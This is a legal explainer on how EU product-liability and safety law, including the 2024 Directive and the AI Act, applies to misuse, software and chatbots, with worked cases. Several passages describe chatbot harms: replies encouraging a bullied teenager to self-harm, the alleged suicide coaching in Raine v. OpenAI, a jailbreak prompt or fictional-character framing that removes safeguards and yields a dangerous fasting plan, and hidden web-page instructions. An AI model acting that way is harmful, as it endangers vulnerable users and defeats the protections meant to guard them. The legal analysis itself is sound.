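Suppose a woman stands on the top step of a ladder despite a label warning against it, the ladder tips over, and her damage comes to 20,000 euros. If the court finds that the ladder should have remained stable, it is defective. If the court also puts her share of the fault at 40 per cent, she receives 12,000 euros. But if the court finds that the ladder was stable enough, she receives nothing under the Directive, even if she was hardly at fault.

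| Accident, with damage of 20,000 euros | Defective? | Share of fault | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on the top step of a ladder that tips too easily | Yes | 40% | 12,000 euros |
| Toddler on the same ladder | Yes | None | 20,000 euros |
| Adult on the top step of a ladder that is stable enough | No | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Motorcyclist on a sound ladder | No | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Motorcyclist on a ladder with a cracked rail | Yes | Up to 100% | Possibly 0 |

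The last row shows that unreasonable misuse is not a defence in its own right. The court ignores the motorcycle when it decides how safe the ladder had to be, but a ladder with a cracked rail is defective even for ordinary uses such as changing a light bulb. If the crack contributed to the motorcyclist's fall, he has a claim in principle, but the court would probably reduce it to little or nothing under Article 13(2) because of his behaviour.

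The same behaviour can count at both stages. Losing concentration at a machine is misuse that the manufacturer must allow for, but it may also be a fault that reduces the claim. A user who ignored a clear warning label is more likely to be at fault. But if courts refused all compensation whenever a user had ignored a label, the label would protect the manufacturer almost as well as if it had cured the defect, which is hard to reconcile with recital 31.

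The Directive does not specify how to calculate the shares. The German bill refers to section 254 of the Civil Code, under which courts mainly weigh how far each side caused the damage. For damaged property, the bill also counts the fault of whoever had control of the item. If a friend borrows a camera and drops it while carelessly climbing a defective ladder, the owner may therefore receive less compensation from the ladder manufacturer.

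Children are in a stronger position because German law does not hold those under seven responsible for damage, so a toddler cannot share the fault. A parent's carelessness should not reduce the child's claim either. Article 13(2) also covers the fault of people for whom the injured person is responsible, but a toddler is not responsible for its parents. They are third parties, whose acts do not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from them.

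The only example of an injured person's fault in Recital 55 is negligently failing to install a software update that would have prevented or lessened the damage. The Commission's and the Council's versions contained no example, according to a Council of the European Union comparison of the drafts. The example came from the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products*, which referred to anyone who "failed to install" the update. The final text added "negligently", presumably to protect owners who had no good way of knowing that an update existed. Parliament had also wanted to mention people who do not back up their files, but the final recitals do not treat this as an example of fault.

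## Software and AI under both branches

The Regulation defines a product as "any item" and does not mention software. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for businesses, which do not bind the courts, interpret this to include intangible items such as apps and chatbots. They exclude services, but a product that people use as part of a service still counts, such as a rented bike or a gym treadmill. The guidelines also extend safety to mental health, so a product's design and foreseen use should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

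The 2024 Directive defines software as a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether a program runs on the user's phone or on the provider's server, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Liability law covers only certain kinds of harm. It covers psychological damage only if the damage is medically recognised, which under recital 21 means that it affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment.

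| What happens to a chatbot's user | Safety Regulation | 2024 Directive, if a defect caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly and feels anxious | Relevant risk | No compensation below the medical threshold |
| Develops a depression that needs treatment | Relevant risk | Compensation |
| Injures himself | Relevant risk | Compensation |
| Loses his savings on a bad investment tip | Not a health or safety risk | No compensation |
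| Loses private photos because the software deletes them | Not a health or safety risk | Compensation, unless he can recover them for free |

### Is wrong advice a defective product?

In *KRONE* (C-65/20), decided in June 2021, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and the 1985 Directive did not cover services. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

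Gerhard Wagner's *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme* (2026), an opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, applies the case to chatbots. Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, concludes that product liability does not apply even if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and the user falls ill. He concedes that the Court's main argument is weaker now that the new Directive covers some digital services, so he relies instead on recital 13, under which information is not a product. He also argues on principle that judging information means weighing freedom of expression against other rights, and that the concept of a defect is unsuitable for that.

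A group of European law professors takes the opposite view in the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). They would limit *KRONE* to information that a system merely displays, and they vary the horseradish case to show the difference. If a social media platform shows a user someone else's post with the wrong time in it, the platform benefits from *KRONE*. If the platform's AI composes the recipe itself and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The same applies if faulty training leads the AI to pick the one wrong recipe among many correct ones.

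Recital 32 supports this reading. It refers to the legitimate expectation that a product's software is designed "to prevent hazardous product behaviour". It also states that a manufacturer that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A chatbot's behaviour is almost entirely text, so the recital would hardly apply to chatbots if all of that text were exempt as information. The examples in recital 13, media files and e-books, also have fixed content, while a chatbot composes its answer when someone asks.

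MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* mentions another argument against extending *KRONE*. An AI model might be a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The Directive treats such services as components and gives the traffic data in a navigation system as an example, which is information. Wagner's point about free expression remains serious, but the professors' reading fits the text better, though only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

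Even if generated text is not exempt, the chatbot still has to be a product and not a service. The European Law Institute likens the distinction to driving one's own car versus taking a taxi, and asks who chooses the software, decides when to run it, enters the input and checks the result. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot does all four, so the chatbot is a product. A patient whose hospital uses AI to look for tumours does none, so the hospital provides her with a service. The AI is still a product, however, and she can claim against its developer.

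Christiane Wendehorst, one of the professors who wrote that analysis, evidently does not consider the question settled. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Wendehorst, 2026), she urged the German legislature to clarify that "software" covers all digital products. She warned that it would otherwise remain uncertain whether people can claim compensation for addiction or depression caused by the design of online games and social media.

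### Products that change after sale

A software manufacturer often keeps control of its product for years, whereas a ladder manufacturer loses control when the ladder leaves the factory or soon afterwards. Under the Directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates or authorises others to change the product. This control affects the test for a defect in several ways.

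A court normally judges a product by the safety that people could expect when it reached the market or, if the manufacturer keeps control of it after that, when that control ends (Article 7). A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates (Recital 51), but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous flaw and did not may still be liable for the resulting damage.

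At the committee's hearing, Martin Schmidt-Kessel, a law professor in Bayreuth, described this as a duty to maintain safety (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung*, 2026). He said that if a self-learning AI develops in a dangerous direction, the manufacturer has to correct it for as long as the manufacturer has control.

Article 7 lists the ability to learn as a separate circumstance, so a manufacturer cannot argue that a chatbot was harmless at launch and learned its harmful behaviour from users. Under recital 40, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, in which case the modified chatbot counts as a new product and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. A chatbot that went on sale before 9 December 2026 could probably come under the new Directive in this way, though a routine update would not be enough.

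Interconnection widens the range of uses that a manufacturer should expect. The maker of a smart heater has to consider that another company's voice assistant may mishear a command and turn the heater up in a child's bedroom. But under recital 18, the heater's maker is liable for a defect in the assistant only if it consented to the connection or presented the assistant as part of its own product. The fact that the two can be connected is not enough.

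### When usage records reveal misuse

Suppose a company releases a recipe chatbot, and after six months its records show that thousands of users ask it how much of a medicine they can take. The company can no longer argue, as it might have at launch, that nobody would ask a recipe chatbot about medicine. Because the company still controls the chatbot, a court can take into account what it has learnt since launch, and should expect it to make the answers safe or block them.

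The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect does not help manufacturers much either, because it now depends on the state of knowledge throughout the period of control. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence under the German statute. The German internet industry association eco objects that the psychological effects of AI systems can be hard to foresee. That may be true of a new kind of chatbot in its first weeks, but the objection becomes less convincing as the company receives complaints.

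If someone is injured in the first week, before the records show any pattern, the court should presumably judge the chatbot as of that week. Even if the records show a million users misusing it in the same way, this proves only that the misuse is foreseeable. The court must still decide whether the misuse is unreasonable, as with the teenagers who inhaled solvent. A company gains little by keeping no records, since the test is what it should have expected rather than what it knew.

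### Attacks by third parties

If a hacker exploits a flaw in an internet-connected boiler, raises the water temperature and scalds the owner, the hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under Article 13(1) if the boiler was defective. Poor cybersecurity can be a defect under Article 7. The rule makes sense because protection against attacks is part of the safety that people expect from such a boiler, and because the victim will rarely find the hacker.

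The court must still find a defect. If an attack defeats a boiler's good, up-to-date security, and no one could reasonably have expected the boiler to withstand it, the owner has no claim under the Directive. The same reasoning should apply if a chatbot reads a web page and follows instructions that a stranger hid there.

The Directive covers the destruction and corruption of data but not leaks. It may therefore cover the owner's loss if the intruder deletes family photos, but if he publishes them, the owner would have to rely on data protection law.

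### Facts that the court presumes

A defect is difficult to prove if the evidence lies in an AI model on someone else's server. Article 10 therefore contains five rebuttable presumptions, under which the court takes a fact as proved unless the manufacturer disproves it.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
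| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, or in ordinary circumstances, caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes such damage | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

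The first presumption makes usage records valuable to claimants. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose these records and, under recital 42, to compile them into a new document. Under recital 48, a claimant relying on the last presumption does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Recital 46 illustrates an obvious malfunction with a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. An obvious malfunction is harder to identify in software, because the court needs some idea of what the program should never do. Misuse can also make the manufacturer's defence harder. Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who represents companies, told the Bundestag committee about an artificial hip that fails in a patient who has run marathons or gone show jumping. He fears that the manufacturer will find it very hard to rebut the presumptions, even if the patient's sport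 caused the failure.

Wagner points out that Articles 7(1) and 10(2)(b) of the Directive contradict each other. Under Article 7(1), a product without the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10(2)(b), breaching a mandatory safety rule only creates a presumption of defectiveness. A manufacturer that broke a rule but can show that its product was safe anyway could therefore win under Article 10 but not under Article 7. Wendehorst also called the Directive contradictory on this subject, and both advised Germany to copy the text as it stands and leave the problem to the Court of Justice.

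The Court might distinguish between types of rules. If a law prescribes how safe the product itself must be, for instance how much force it takes to open a cap, a product that falls short would be defective, whereas breaching a law that prescribes a procedure or a record would only create a presumption of defectiveness. Recital 46 offers some support, as its example is a product that lacks a legally required logging function.

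### The AI Act as a safety rule

Article 9 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Unlike recital 31 of the Directive, the definition does not exclude unreasonable misuse.

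A provider might supply a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency and intend dispatchers to check each ranking, but on busy nights they stop. If the provider never assessed the risk that dispatchers would stop checking, and a patient suffers harm because the system ranked her call too low, she could point to the breach of Article 9. The court would then presume that the system was defective. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the system was as safe as people could expect despite the missing assessment.

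She cannot do this yet because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, through a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as emergency calls, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including AI that exploits people's age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems. *Haftungsrisiken und Urheberrecht beim Einsatz von KI*, a German paper on liability for AI, places them in the limited-risk group, whose transparency duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. These include telling users that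 they are dealing with a machine. A breach of that duty would probably not help someone harmed by a chatbot's advice to claim compensation, because the duty is not meant to prevent that kind of damage.

### A teenager and a chatbot for adults

Suppose a company launches a general-purpose chatbot in January 2027. Its terms exclude anyone under eighteen, but users only have to enter a date of birth to sign up. A fifteen-year-old whose classmates bully her enters a false date and talks to the chatbot every night for weeks. Its replies affirm her view that her situation is hopeless and eventually encourage her to hurt herself. She does, and needs treatment for her injuries and depression.

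American courts are already hearing similar cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him. In another case, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms.

Under safety law, an authority could act before anyone is hurt. Teenagers lie about their age online, so their use of the chatbot is foreseeable regardless of its terms of use. The Regulation gives particular weight to children, and the Commission's guidelines include depression among the risks. If tests show that the chatbot encourages distressed users to harm themselves, the authority could demand better safeguards or take it off the market, but neither measure would pay for the girl's treatment.

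For that she needs a product liability claim. In Wagner's view, the claim fails because the harm came from information, so she would have to sue for negligence under national law. If the chatbot is a product, as the professors believe, the court would then decide whether it is defective.

The terms of use do not protect the company much. They work like a warning label, and recital 31 expressly mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. The girl is not an intended user, but that may not matter, because encouraging a distressed person to self-harm is dangerous at any age. Her lawyer could argue that this is an obvious malfunction, and the stored conversations would show what the chatbot wrote.

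The causal link is likely to be the hardest part to prove. The chatbot did not injure her directly, and the bullying may have led her to harm herself even without it. The Directive largely leaves national law to decide when a person's own act breaks the causal chain. The presumptions may help if she can show that the replies were a likely cause. If the replies and the bullying both caused the harm, the classmates' behaviour does not reduce the company's liability. The court could still reduce her compensation for her own fault, but with a child in this state it would probably do so cautiously, if at all.

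Now suppose the user is a healthy adult who wants an extreme fasting plan. The chatbot refuses and explains the danger. He finds a prompt on a forum, pastes it in to disable the safeguards, follows the plan the chatbot then gives him and ends up in hospital.

His behaviour is foreseeable, because people share such tricks openly. It is also usually lawful, so the wording of recital 46 does not exclude it. A safety authority could therefore ask the company to close the gap. But in a liability case, the court would probably consider the misuse unreasonable, because he knew about the danger and worked to remove the protection against it. In that respect he is more like the solvent sniffers than a tired machine operator.

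Much depends on how hard it was for him to get around the safeguard. If he only had to add that the plan was for a character in a novel, the safeguard was weak for everyone, and a court might find that the public is entitled to a better one. The case against the company would be stronger still if there were records of thousands of users succeeding with the same sentence. Even then, the court could heavily reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault.

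### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

People who cannot use the product liability rules have to rely on national law, where they usually need to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help them. It would have given claimants access to evidence about AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the Council.

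A year later, the European Parliament argued about bringing it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dispute divided the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, disagreed, arguing that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that no more regulation is needed.

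The 2024 Directive already treats a defective AI system much like any other defective product, at least if Wagner is wrong about chatbots. The AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a claim for compensation. A revived AI Liability Directive would matter most for harm that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss.

Wagner approves of the withdrawal and considers ordinary tort law the right place to protect personality rights against AI. Wendehorst is less comfortable leaving everything to the courts, which she warns may use the AI Act's new duties to develop fault-based liability in ways companies cannot fully predict. She points out that Germany could write clearer rules without waiting for the EU.
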